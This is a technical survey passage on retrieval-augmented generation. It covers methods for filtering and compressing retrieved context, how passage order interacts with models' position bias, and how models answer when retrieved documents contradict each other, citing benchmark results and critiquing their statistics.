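A filter that keeps or discards whole passages leaves in place any distracting sentences inside the passages it keeps. Take this invented passage, retrieved for the question "Who built the ferry that serves Orrin Island today?":

> The Orrin Island service began in 1931. Its first ferry, the *Petrel*, came from the Dunmore yard. Since 1988 the island has relied on the *Marta*. Kessel & Sons built the *Marta*, along with the harbour crane.

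The passage contains the answer, Kessel & Sons, but its second sentence names the builder of a different ferry. This is common because facts of the same kind tend to appear close together in a text. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Araki and colleagues, 2023) describes models that receive the supporting sentence but are distracted by nearby sentences on similar topics.

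### Selecting sentences

The method of Wang and colleagues, FILCO, trains a language model to read the question and the passages and write out only the useful text. To make training examples, the researchers first have to label the useful sentence. They do this in three ways, which generally rely on knowing the correct answer:

- String inclusion picks the first sentence that contains the answer.
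- Lexical overlap picks the sentence that shares the most words with the answer or, in fact-checking, with the claim.
- Conditional cross-mutual information picks the sentence that most raises the generator's probability of giving the right answer. The score is P(answer | sentence, question) / P(answer | question), so a sentence that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 2.5.

String inclusion worked best on Natural Questions, and the third measure worked best on HotpotQA and fact-checking. One of the paper's examples is the claim that people began to domesticate horses around 2000 BCE. Lexical overlap wrongly picks a sentence about chariot burials from about 2000 BCE and misses the next sentence, which puts domestication at about 3500 BCE. A filter trained on such labels would learn to keep distractors. The labels also mark only one sentence per example, which suits questions that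 need a single fact.

*Provence* (Chirkova, Formal and colleagues, 2025) can keep any number of sentences from a passage. The researchers had Llama-3-8B answer each training question from one passage and cite the sentences it used, or write "No answer". They labelled the cited sentences as the text to keep, then trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, to predict whether each token belongs to that text. Provence keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens score above a threshold.

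DeBERTa reads the question and the passage together, as a cross-encoder reranker does, so one model can both rerank and prune. It scores the passage and labels its tokens in a single forward pass. The combined model was as good at ranking passages as the reranker it started from.

### Rewriting passages and dropping words

RECOMP (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) has two versions. The first ranks sentences by how close their embeddings are to the question's and keeps a fixed number of the closest. It scores each sentence in isolation, whereas Provence processes the sentence together with the rest of its passage. The second is a 775-million-parameter summariser trained on summaries that GPT-3.5 generated from five retrieved documents.

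The summariser can return an empty summary. When Xu and colleagues trained it for predicting text, they replaced a summary with an empty one if the language model predicted the text better without any documents. An empty summary leaves the generator with only what it learned in training, so a system that must support its answers with documents should search again or abstain.

LongLLMLingua, from 2024, deletes individual tokens. A language model estimates how predictable each token is with and without the question, and the method keeps the tokens whose predictability changes most. The user sets the amount to delete in advance, although the right amount varies from passage to passage. Chirkova and colleagues argue that token-dropping methods remove words a reader can do without, and are poorly suited to removing whole irrelevant statements.

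### Selecting inside the model

As a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate each word of the answer. *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents Sparse RAG, in which the generator processes each document separately, together with the question, and estimates the probability that the document is relevant. It then writes the answer using only the caches of documents whose probability is above a threshold. Sparse RAG discards whole documents, but it does not need a separate filter model.

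ReFilter, by Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, puts no retrieved text in the prompt. A separate encoder turns each retrieved token j into a vector cⱼ, and a gate gives that token a weight between 0 and 1:

γⱼ = σ(w · [cⱼ; h] + a).

Here h is the generator's internal state at the end of its input, w and a are learned values, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. ReFilter multiplies each weight by a learned value for the token's position, adds up the weighted vectors, rescales the sum, and adds it to h. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so many tokens can get high weights at once. But because of the rescaling, distracting tokens with substantial weights can still dilute the evidence.

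### Cutting spans for search agents

Search agents collect long web pages, most of which have little to do with the question. *DeepResearch-Slice* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts where the useful spans start and end. Ordinary code then copies those spans word for word, so this step can omit text but can't add any that wasn't on the page.

Lu and colleagues support the method with a simple model. If a generator can effectively take in T of N segments, the one useful segment is among them with probability T/N, which approaches zero as N grows. If the slicer finds that segment with probability q, slicing helps when q > T/N. The model assumes that q doesn't fall as N grows, which seems optimistic because more text also gives the slicer more segments that resemble the useful one.

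### Accuracy before and after

The table shows a main result for each method. The times in seconds are averages from a test by Chirkova and colleagues, who used five passages per question and one graphics processor.

| Method | Generator | Text removed | Accuracy before and after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILCO | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 44–64% | 47.6 → 61.8 (Natural Questions, five passages) | A 3B model writes out the kept text |
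| RECOMP | Flan-UL2 | 90–95% | Relative loss of under 10% | 0.2 s to select sentences, 10 s to summarise |
| LongLLMLingua | Llama-2-7B | Set by the user | Below Provence at similar compression | 3.9 s |
| Provence | Llama-2-7B | 50–80% | Little or no loss, and a gain on PopQA | 0.5 s, or almost none when joined to a reranker |
| Sparse RAG | Gemini XXS, fine-tuned | 61% of documents | 65.4 → 67.7 (PopQA) | Fine-tuning the generator |
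| ReFilter | Llama-3-8B | All text leaves the prompt | 30.3 → 36.9 (average F1, four sets) | Training, and 675 MB of stored vectors |
| DeepResearch-Slice | Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported | 19.1 → 33.0 (average, six sets) | Not reported |

The rows are not comparable because the generators, questions and scoring differ. Even within the FILCO study, the gain with one passage and Llama 2 was 8.6 points on Natural Questions but only 0.2 on TriviaQA.

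The ReFilter figure comes from training the module separately on each question set. When Chen and colleagues trained it on general data instead, Llama-3-8B still scored higher with ReFilter than with ordinary retrieval (33.3 against 30.3), but Qwen2.5-14B did not (34.2 against 34.3), and neither did the smallest model. The benefit depends partly on having training questions that resemble the real ones.

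The ReFilter paper also tests the method with noise, replacing 33% and then 66% of the retrieved text with irrelevant medical text from Wikipedia. With each generator, ReFilter lost less accuracy than the other methods. The medical text works more like random documents than like passages that are on topic but lack the answer, so the test is easier than it sounds. The replacement can also delete the evidence. A method that makes less use of the documents would then lose less accuracy, even if it were no better at ignoring noise.

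The gain from DeepResearch-Slice is measured against a suspiciously low baseline. On Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 23% without slicing and 42% with it. In the reranking tests of Cuconasu and colleagues, the same model scored 68% on those three sets with five densely retrieved passages and no pruning. The two studies differ in retrieval and scoring, but a gap this large suggests that something besides distraction lowered the baseline. Lu and colleagues describe the DeepResearch-Slice paper as ongoing work, and their main results cover only ordinary retrieval, without added noise.

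### Gains in speed

A shorter prompt saves computation even if the deleted text would not have affected the answer. When Provence removed 49% of the text, Llama-2-7B generated answers twice as fast in batches of 256 questions, but only 1.2 times as fast with one question at a time. A system that handles one question at a time would therefore gain little, and running the pruner as a separate step would cancel some of that gain. LongLLMLingua is poorly suited to a small generator because its pruner, itself a 7-billion-parameter model, has to process the full text before the generator receives the shortened version.

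ReFilter likewise saves time only when questions are processed in batches. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it took 280 milliseconds for a single question, compared with 212 for ordinary retrieval. At a batch size of 64, it took 129 milliseconds, compared with 159.

Zhu and colleagues separate speed from robustness most clearly, because they also tested a version that processes the documents separately but keeps them all. On a smartphone with 20 documents, ordinary retrieval took 95.9 seconds per question, this version took 39.7, and Sparse RAG, which also drops documents, took 37.4. Dropping documents saved only 2.3 of the 58.5 seconds, and the rest came from processing the documents without relating them to one another.

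The effects on accuracy are quite different:

| Exact match | Ordinary retrieval | Separate documents, all kept | Sparse RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 65.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| TriviaQA | 46.2 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| HotpotQA | 43.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |

Processing documents separately lowered the HotpotQA score by 4 points, probably because the model could not relate one document to another as it read them. Dropping irrelevant documents made up for that loss. On HotpotQA, Sparse RAG was thus much faster than ordinary retrieval and about as accurate, though its F1 score was slightly lower. Its lead on TriviaQA was also small for a test of 500 questions.

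Vectors and caches make an answer harder to check than text does. *EnComp* (2026) recommends precomputed vectors when the corpus is fixed and the builder can adapt the generator to them, and pruning the text for each question when people need to inspect the evidence or the generator has to stay unchanged.

### What compression can lose

The ferry passage shows how each kind of compression can damage evidence. These outputs are also invented.

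| Method | Text that reaches the generator | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection | The Orrin Island service began in 1931. Its first ferry, the *Petrel*, came from the Dunmore yard. Kessel & Sons built the *Marta*, along with the harbour crane. | Nothing connects the *Marta* to the island |
| Token dropping | Orrin Island ferry *Petrel* came Dunmore yard. Island relied *Marta*. Kessel & Sons built *Marta*. | "First" and "since 1988" are gone, so both ferries look current |
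| Summary | Kessel & Sons built the Orrin Island ferry in 1988. | The passage dates the ferry's service, not its construction |

In the first row, the missing sentence leaves the Dunmore yard as the only builder that the text links to the island. That sentence looks unimportant on its own because it names no builder. The summary gives the right builder but adds a date that the passage doesn't support. A reader who checks the answer against the summary will find the date there, so a system should keep the original passage for checking. Xu and colleagues did not train their summariser specifically to be faithful to its sources. Extractive methods can't add a claim, but they can change what a sentence implies by removing its neighbours.

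*Relevant but Incomplete* (2026) measured how often compression breaks the chain of facts linking a question to its answer. In one example, the compressed prompt kept the subject of the question and the answer but lost the fact connecting them, that Tim DuBois was born in Southwest City. At a compression ratio of 0.30, which normally means keeping 30% of the tokens, between 34% and 54% of questions that depend on such a chain lost part of it. The usual check, whether the answer string is still in the prompt, would miss these cases.

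Provence reads a whole passage before cutting it, which helps it account for links between sentences. In their tests, Chirkova and colleagues also forced it to keep the title so that the generator would have the passage's topic. But Provence processes one passage at a time. If one passage says where DuBois was born and the question asks about that town, a pruner given only the passage on the town may fail to connect it to the question. When the researchers inserted answer sentences into unrelated text, Provence usually found them, except at the very beginning and end.

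Stricter thresholds make such losses more likely. On PopQA, Sparse RAG's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when it kept an average of 6.0 documents instead of 7.8.

### Whether strong generators benefit

Most of these methods were developed with small or old generators. Chirkova and colleagues chose a weaker generator for their main tests because it relies more on the documents. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested whether the benefits carry over to other generators. They compressed the text for each question once and gave the same compressed text to up to 20 generators, from 7-billion-parameter open models to commercial ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

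On 500 HotpotQA questions, RECOMP's sentence selector raised the weakest generator's score by 23.8 points and lowered the strongest generator's score by 0.2. The average gain across generators was 7.4 points. This version of RECOMP had been trained on HotpotQA, so the test favoured it.

On 323 questions from an open-domain version of Natural Questions, pruning mostly lowered accuracy:

| Compressor | Question set | Generators | Average change |
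|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP, sentence selection | HotpotQA | 20 | +7.4 |
| RECOMP, summaries | HotpotQA | 11 | −0.2 |
| EXIT, sentence selection | HotpotQA | 20 | +1.7 |
| EXIT, sentence selection | Natural Questions | 8 | −1.9 |
| Provence | Natural Questions | 20 | −2.3 |
| RECOMP, sentence selection | Natural Questions | 20 | −2.7 |

A 2-point loss may be acceptable for a prompt half as long, but it isn't a gain in robustness. The study's 18.4-point gain from summaries on MuSiQue is partly due to the setup, because the summariser could draw on up to 20 paragraphs, while the generators without summaries saw only the first eight.

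The averages also hide many changes in both directions. With RECOMP on HotpotQA, 19.1% of all answers went from wrong to right. Of the answers that had been right, 35.7% became wrong, or nearly 12% of all answers. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test the causes. One plausible explanation is that a pruner helps when it recognises evidence better than the generator does. RECOMP's selector has 110 million parameters and judges sentences one by one, so its choices may add little for a strong generator, while its mistakes still reduce accuracy.

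The evaluation used exact match, so some of the weakest generator's gain could come from shorter or better-formatted answers, though a word-overlap metric showed the same pattern. The models tested also don't include the leading ones of 2026. If the trend continues, those models would gain even less accuracy from this kind of pruning, and the main reason to use it with them would be to reduce cost.

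A builder who changes the generator should therefore retest the pruner against the full passages. No extra model runs are needed to count the answers that pruning corrects and those it makes wrong, and the latter show which qualifiers and links the pruner tends to cut.

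## Ordering the passages in the prompt

The simplest way to order the retrieved passages is to keep their ranking, with the top-ranked passage first. If the question comes after the passages, this puts the top-ranked one furthest from it. Whether another order works better depends on how strong the model's position bias is and whether the system can identify the most useful passages.

### The lost-in-the-middle experiment

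Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, moved one relevant passage to different places in a prompt and kept the other passages the same. They used 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. The other passages were those that a dense retriever ranked highest among passages without the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a reference string when the prompt held 20 passages.

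| Model | No passages | Relevant passage only | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

When the relevant passage was 10th of 20, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no passages at all. Position explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because adding the 19 distractors lowered it from 88.3% to 75.8% even when the relevant passage came first.

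The U-shaped curve in "Lost in the Middle" is steep only for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It is shallow for Claude-1.3 and MPT, whose scores vary by less than 5 points across positions, and LongChat does well only when the relevant passage comes first.

To test whether the models expected search results to arrive in order of relevance, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, but the U-shape remained. Putting the question both before and after the passages made little difference.

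The bias probably comes from how these models process text. *RoToR* (2025) attributes it to the way a model encodes each token's position and to the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. *Found in the Middle* (2024) reports that models give more attention to the first and last passages regardless of their content.

### Different models, different patterns

In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested shorter prompts of 5 and 10 passages, placing the relevant passage in every position. With five passages from Natural Questions and distractors found by BM25, moving the relevant passage from first place to last lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 12.5% but raised Mixtral-8x7B's by 6.8%. On HotpotQA, Llama-2-7B showed the reverse of the 2023 pattern, with better results in the three middle positions than at either end.

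The bias nearly disappeared when the distractors were random documents. The same move changed Llama-2-7B's score by 1.2% and Mixtral's by 2.0%. A position test that uses random documents can therefore miss a bias that appears with real search results.

The best position for the relevant passage can also vary for the same model. Llama-2-7B did best with the relevant passage near the end of the 20-passage prompts used by Liu and colleagues, but near the start of the five-passage prompts used by Hutter and colleagues. The two studies also used different instructions, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Developers can't assume that the best position reported for a model will hold in another prompt.

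### Favoured positions also help distractors

In their 2025 study of position bias, Cuconasu and colleagues varied the positions of both relevant and distracting passages. They first placed one relevant passage among four weak distractors. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% when the relevant passage was second to 82.7% when it was last, right before the question. This 3.7-point range is much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point range, but the prompts were also shorter and the distractors weaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

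They then placed a hard distractor at different positions among weak ones, with no relevant passage in the prompt. The distracting effect of the whole set on Qwen was 36 to 44% when the hard distractor was at either end, and 28 to 34% when it was in the middle. Passages at either end thus tend to influence Qwen more, whether they are useful or misleading.

A third test put both kinds of passage in the prompt:

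| Hard distractor | Relevant 1st | Relevant 2nd | Relevant 3rd | Relevant 4th | Relevant 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Accuracy is 76.7% with the relevant passage last and the hard distractor third, and 71.6% with the two swapped. A system that can distinguish them could gain 5 points by ordering them correctly, but one that orders them at random would average about 74%. The distractor's presence matters more than its position. Including it lowers accuracy by 6 to 7 points on average, while moving it from third place to fifth lowers accuracy by only about one more point.

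### Five orders for the same passages

For a test with real search results, Cuconasu and colleagues took the top 5 and top 10 passages for 1,500 short factual questions and arranged them in five ways:

- Sequential keeps the ranking, with the best passage first.
- Inverse reverses it, so the best passage comes right before the question.
- Shuffle puts the passages in random order.
- MaxRelevance puts the highest-ranked passages where a relevant passage had helped most in the controlled test. For Qwen with five passages, it fills positions 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2 in that order.
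- MinDistraction puts the highest-ranked passages where a hard distractor had done least harm, filling positions 3, 2, 4, 1 and 5.

The table gives accuracy with the top five passages from the dense retriever BGE after reranking.

| Model | Sequential | Inverse | Shuffle | MaxRelevance | MinDistraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
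| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of these results differs significantly from the result of shuffling the passages. The researchers' explanation is that relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top. An order that puts the top-ranked passages in favoured positions therefore helps both, and the effects roughly cancel out.

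This explanation fits the controlled results, but other factors probably contribute. Order matters little when several of the five passages are relevant, because one of them is likely to be in a good position under any order. It also matters little when none is relevant, because the answer isn't there to find. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 72.1% on these three question sets with no passages, which leaves little room for their order to matter.

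### What the test could have missed

The researchers call random order statistically equivalent to the more sophisticated ones, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists. For Qwen, shuffling beat the ranked order by 2.5 points, or 37 questions out of 1,500. Let b be the number of questions answered correctly only with shuffling, and c the number answered correctly only with the ranked order. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the Wilcoxon test they used amounts to calculating

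z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and calling the difference significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The result depends on how many questions changed outcome in either direction:

| Questions that change outcome | Smallest significant difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 30% | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

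A gap of 37 questions would be non-significant only if at least 357 questions, or 24% of the total, changed outcome. Reordering would then have affected many individual answers while barely changing the average. The researchers may instead have tested each question set separately, but with only 500 questions the test would have even less power. Either way, the test could easily miss a real effect of one or two points.

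Cuconasu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model, retriever and number of passages. Inverse order beat sequential order in 12 of them and scored about one point higher on average across all 14. The combinations share the same questions, so the results are not independent, but they suggest a slight benefit from putting the best passage next to the question.

MaxRelevance, which requires a controlled test on each model, was on average no better than inverse order. It beat shuffling significantly in one case, scoring 71.0% against 68.9% with ten passages from BGE without reranking. There were 56 possible comparisons with shuffling, so at the 5% significance level chance alone would produce two or three such results.

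### Longer prompts and prompts with images

These tests used passages of about 256 tokens, so even the ten-passage prompts held only about 2,600 tokens of retrieved text. They provide little evidence about prompts with 50 or 100 passages, or about questions that need facts from several passages, which can't all be in the best position.

Jin and colleagues tested deeper retrieval with an order that puts the top-ranked passages at both ends and the lowest-ranked in the middle. The passage ranked i out of k goes to position

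- (i + 1) / 2 if i is odd,
- k + 1 − i / 2 if i is even.

With five passages, the prompt lists them in the order 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, numbered by retrieval rank. The researchers tested this ordering with two retrievers on Natural Questions and PopQA, using Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. The gain was consistent with many passages but negligible with few, which agrees with the results at 5 and 10. They don't give the exact number of passages at which reordering starts to help. For Gemma-2-9B, the upper limit was about 40 passages.

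Putting the best passage first may be a mistake in very long prompts. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the advantage of placing relevant text at the beginning weakens as the input fills more of the context window, while the advantage of placing it at the end remains fairly stable. Models then do better the closer the relevant text is to the end. For such prompts, ordering the passages from worst to best looks safer than splitting the top passages between the beginning and the end.

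Position also matters when the retrieved items are images. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) gave models three charts, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o scored 73.3% with the right chart first, 70.6% with it in the middle and 81.3% with it last. The gap between its best and worst positions grew from 11 points with three charts to 15 points with 20 charts. Llama-3.2-11B did worst when the right chart came last, although the paper describes a consistent U-shape, in which accuracy is lowest in the middle.

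There is little evidence on the leading models of 2026. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which revisits the effects of document order with contemporary models, describes earlier findings as inconsistent and hard to reproduce across models, datasets and evaluation methods. *The Cost of Context* (2026), which studies systems that combine text and images, also describes position effects as unpredictable, usually with a strong preference for one end. Results also vary with the task. *Not Lost After All* (2025) found that five models writing summaries used text from all positions better than earlier measurements had suggested.

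### Position bias inside the retriever

Dense retrievers also have a position bias. Fayyaz and colleagues found that they prefer early mentions, so they may rank a passage too low because its answer comes late in the text. Reordering the prompt cannot help if that passage is left out of it.

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models of different designs as retrievers, each on four sets of about 41,000 synthetic questions. The answers came only from the beginning of a Wikipedia article in one set, the middle in another and the end in a third. The fourth set mixed the three equally. When ranking test passages, all eight models favoured the part they had been trained on, so the training data can largely determine the direction of the bias.

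The researchers then connected four retrievers built on Qwen3-0.6B to the same generator and grouped the test questions by how far into the passage the answer began. They measured sensitivity as

1 − (lowest group score / highest group score).

With one retrieved passage, sensitivity was 0.448 for the worst of the three skewed retrievers and 0.104 for the balanced one, a reduction of 77%. With five passages, the figures were 0.335 and 0.055, a reduction of 84%. Both reductions are relative to deliberately skewed retrievers. An ordinary retriever may be less biased, in which case balanced training would help it less.

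Balanced training can also lower the average score. On three standard retrieval sets, the retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 on a ranking measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.345 for the balanced ones. Their advantage came from two sets in which the evidence mostly appears early. A builder should therefore check where answers tend to occur in the corpus before retraining a retriever. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which BM25 and cross-encoder rerankers were robust to this bias, so adding BM25 results to the candidates may help and take less work than retraining.

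### Choosing an order

For a short prompt, a reasonable default is to put the question after the passages and the highest-ranked passage last (inverse order). The expected gain is only about a point, but reversing a list takes almost no work. Random order did about as well, but the same question could then produce a different prompt, and perhaps a different answer, each time it is asked. With dozens of passages, it is worth comparing inverse order with the both-ends order on the model in use. Order may matter more when passages contradict each other, because one of the competing answers is then in the favoured position.

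More elaborate remedies are harder to apply and less certain to help. *Found in the Middle* corrects the model's attention for position, and *The Cost of Context* reduces attention to whichever end of the text receives too much. Both require access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't provide. Asking the model to concentrate on part of the prompt is easy, but *Attention Instruction* (2024) found that models failed to follow instructions about relative position.

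Measuring a small benefit from reordering can take far more work than the reordering itself. If 15% of questions change outcome between two orders, a builder needs about 12,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. A few hundred questions are enough to detect a large bias like GPT-3.5-Turbo's. If no large bias appears, the effort is better spent on removing hard distractors.

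## Answering when retrieved documents contradict each other

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even when the question is unambiguous. Reordering the passages can favour one of two competing answers, but it can't show which is correct or whether both are. To answer well, a model has to work out why the documents disagree.

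### Kinds of contradiction

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts sets of contradictory documents by the kind of answer they require. The table follows this scheme but splits one category in two.

| Why the documents differ | What the answer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | Give each reading its own answer | "CI" in the police can mean confidential informant or circle inspector |
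| The details are compatible | Combine them | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city |
| The fact has changed | Give the current answer with its date | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage |
| Opinions or findings differ | Report the positions neutrally | Studies and advice differ on fasting for people with diabetes |
| A document is wrong | Discount it | One page gives the date of a *Prison Break* season's last episode as its release date |

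Cattan and colleagues treat the first two rows as one type, complementary information, because one person could accept all the answers. They don't count a difference in precision, such as "April 1912" versus "10 April 1912", as a contradiction.

One set of documents can contain more than one type. Suppose that someone asks "How long does the ferry to Skellan Island take?" and the retriever returns these three invented documents:

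> 1. Harbour notice, May 2025: The crossing from Port Hale takes 35 minutes on the new ferry, which entered service in March.
> 2. Travel guide, 2019: Ferries from Port Hale reach the island in 50 minutes.
> 3. Regional website, 2025: The ferry from Cray Bay takes 80 minutes.

Documents 1 and 2 differ because the crossing has become faster. Documents 1 and 3 differ because they cover different ports, and the question doesn't name one. A good answer would be "35 minutes from Port Hale, since March 2025, and 80 minutes from Cray Bay". It could add that older guides give 50 minutes.

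Small changes to the example would call for a different answer. If the guide said "a little over half an hour", it would be compatible with the notice. If the guide had come out in June 2025, its 50 minutes would probably be a mistake. If the question were whether the island is worth a visit, the answer should report what different visitors thought.

A single label for all three documents would lose one of these distinctions. A model given only a label for outdated information might leave out Cray Bay, and one given only a label for complementary answers might list 50 minutes as a third valid time.

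CONFLICTS, a benchmark by Cattan and colleagues, has 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google results per question. Each question has one label describing how its results relate. Two annotators labelled each set of results independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the labels. They found no contradiction in 161 sets, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false documents. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) adds 100 curated examples of types that web search doesn't reliably return.

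The annotators read long extracts because search snippets can make documents seem to contradict each other when they don't. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. A pruner that cuts too much text could cause the same problem.

### How often models hide a contradiction

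Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) made the first careful measurement on real documents in *WikiContradict*. They started from articles that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as inconsistent and wrote 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages. Some contradictions are explicit, such as whether two or three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse. Others, 36% of the total, are implicit. For example, the model has to subtract 1,195 deaths from 1,959 people aboard to find the number of *Lusitania* survivors in one passage.

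Both passages come from Wikipedia, so Hou and colleagues expect an answer to report both versions without preferring either. They checked five models' answers to 48 questions by hand. With an ordinary prompt, only 2.1% to 10.4% of each model's answers reported both versions neutrally. Most of the others relied on one passage, though some gave both versions and then explained why one was wrong. When the models saw only one passage, they answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time, so they could usually understand the passages.

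Telling the models to consider contradictory information raised Llama-3-70B's score from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Llama's gain came mostly from explicit contradictions (13.3% to 60.0%) rather than implicit ones (5.9% to 17.6%). Both models are old, and each question accounts for about two percentage points.

A model asked to look for contradictions can report ones that don't exist. When Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether passages contradicted each other, it found and explained the contradiction in about 88% of cases. But when they revised the passages to agree, GPT-4 confirmed that there was no contradiction in only 44% of cases, and in the rest it made up reasons why there was one. A system that relies on this question alone could therefore attach false warnings to many answers.

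Later studies suggest that the problem persists, although they measure it differently. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hid two contradictory statements in texts of about 1,000 words. Almost every answer gave one version without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages explanation, but even without that instruction the models failed to report a large majority of the contradictions.

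In CONFLICTS, the plain prompt did worst on conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave the expected kind of answer in only 36.2% of those cases. The typical errors were presenting a single view or leaning strongly towards one. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, got 82.4% from the same model with reasoning off. Reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap, since without it the model scored 65.7% across all conflict types in the first study and 87.9% in the second. Both studies used a language model to judge the answers, and Khatri and colleagues say theirs was more lenient. Each judge agreed with human annotators on about nine answers in ten, so neither study's figure for conflicting opinions is clearly right.

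Longer answers need a finer measure. Liu and colleagues split an answer into single claims and check each claim separately against every document. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A second score averages, over all claims,

|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|),

where D⁺ is the set of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the set that contradict it. If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim scores 0.25. Many earlier measures would simply count this claim as supported. In a test on 2,293 claims with known labels, the method recognised whether the documents conflicted 93% of the time.

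Liu and colleagues then had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write short reports from 100 sets of documents with opposing positions. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in these reports were contested. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreements changed this share by less than two percentage points for each model.

The models may have hidden fewer than half of the disputes, because the method can extract one-sided claims from a balanced report. If a report says that one study favours infinite scrolling on websites and another opposes it, the method may extract a separate claim for each side and count both as contested. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason the detailed instructions seemed to help so little. The score works better for finding claims to check than for estimating how often a model misleads its readers.

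### Naming the type before answering

A system can ask the model why the documents disagree, then ask for an answer that suits the reason. Cattan and colleagues tried this in two calls and in one, and also ran a version that gave the model the annotators' label. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave the expected kind of answer.

| Type | Plain prompt | One call | Two calls | Correct label given |
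|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 78.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2 | 78.8 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Using two calls raised the overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%. Questions with conflicting opinions make up a quarter of the total, and the 37-point gain on them more than accounts for the overall rise. The extra step slightly lowered scores where the documents agreed, probably because the model sometimes wrongly detected a conflict. Across the six model versions tested, using two calls raised the score by 9 points on average, while supplying the correct label raised it by 24.

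The 24-point gain overstates how much the label helps a reader. The label points the model to the behaviour that the judge checks, so some gain is almost guaranteed. The label also did not make the answers more accurate. On questions with a single correct answer, the model included that answer in 90.8% of responses with the plain prompt and 89.9% with the correct label. Even when a model is told that a fact has changed, it must still work out which document is current.

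Models also often get the type wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best classifier in the original study, was right on 65.3% of questions. Khatri and colleagues tested newer models on 406 of the 458 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for a rerun of Gemini 2.5 Flash. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell to 66.7%.

They also repeated the two-call procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers. Their main judge rated 87.9% of answers as the expected kind with the plain prompt, 91.6% with types predicted by the same model and 95.3% with the correct types. With a second judge, the figures were 91.1%, 89.7% and 96.8%, so the benefit of predicted types disappeared. Using types from the more accurate Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed either result. Naming the type may still be worthwhile for questions of opinion, but the original gains may not recur.

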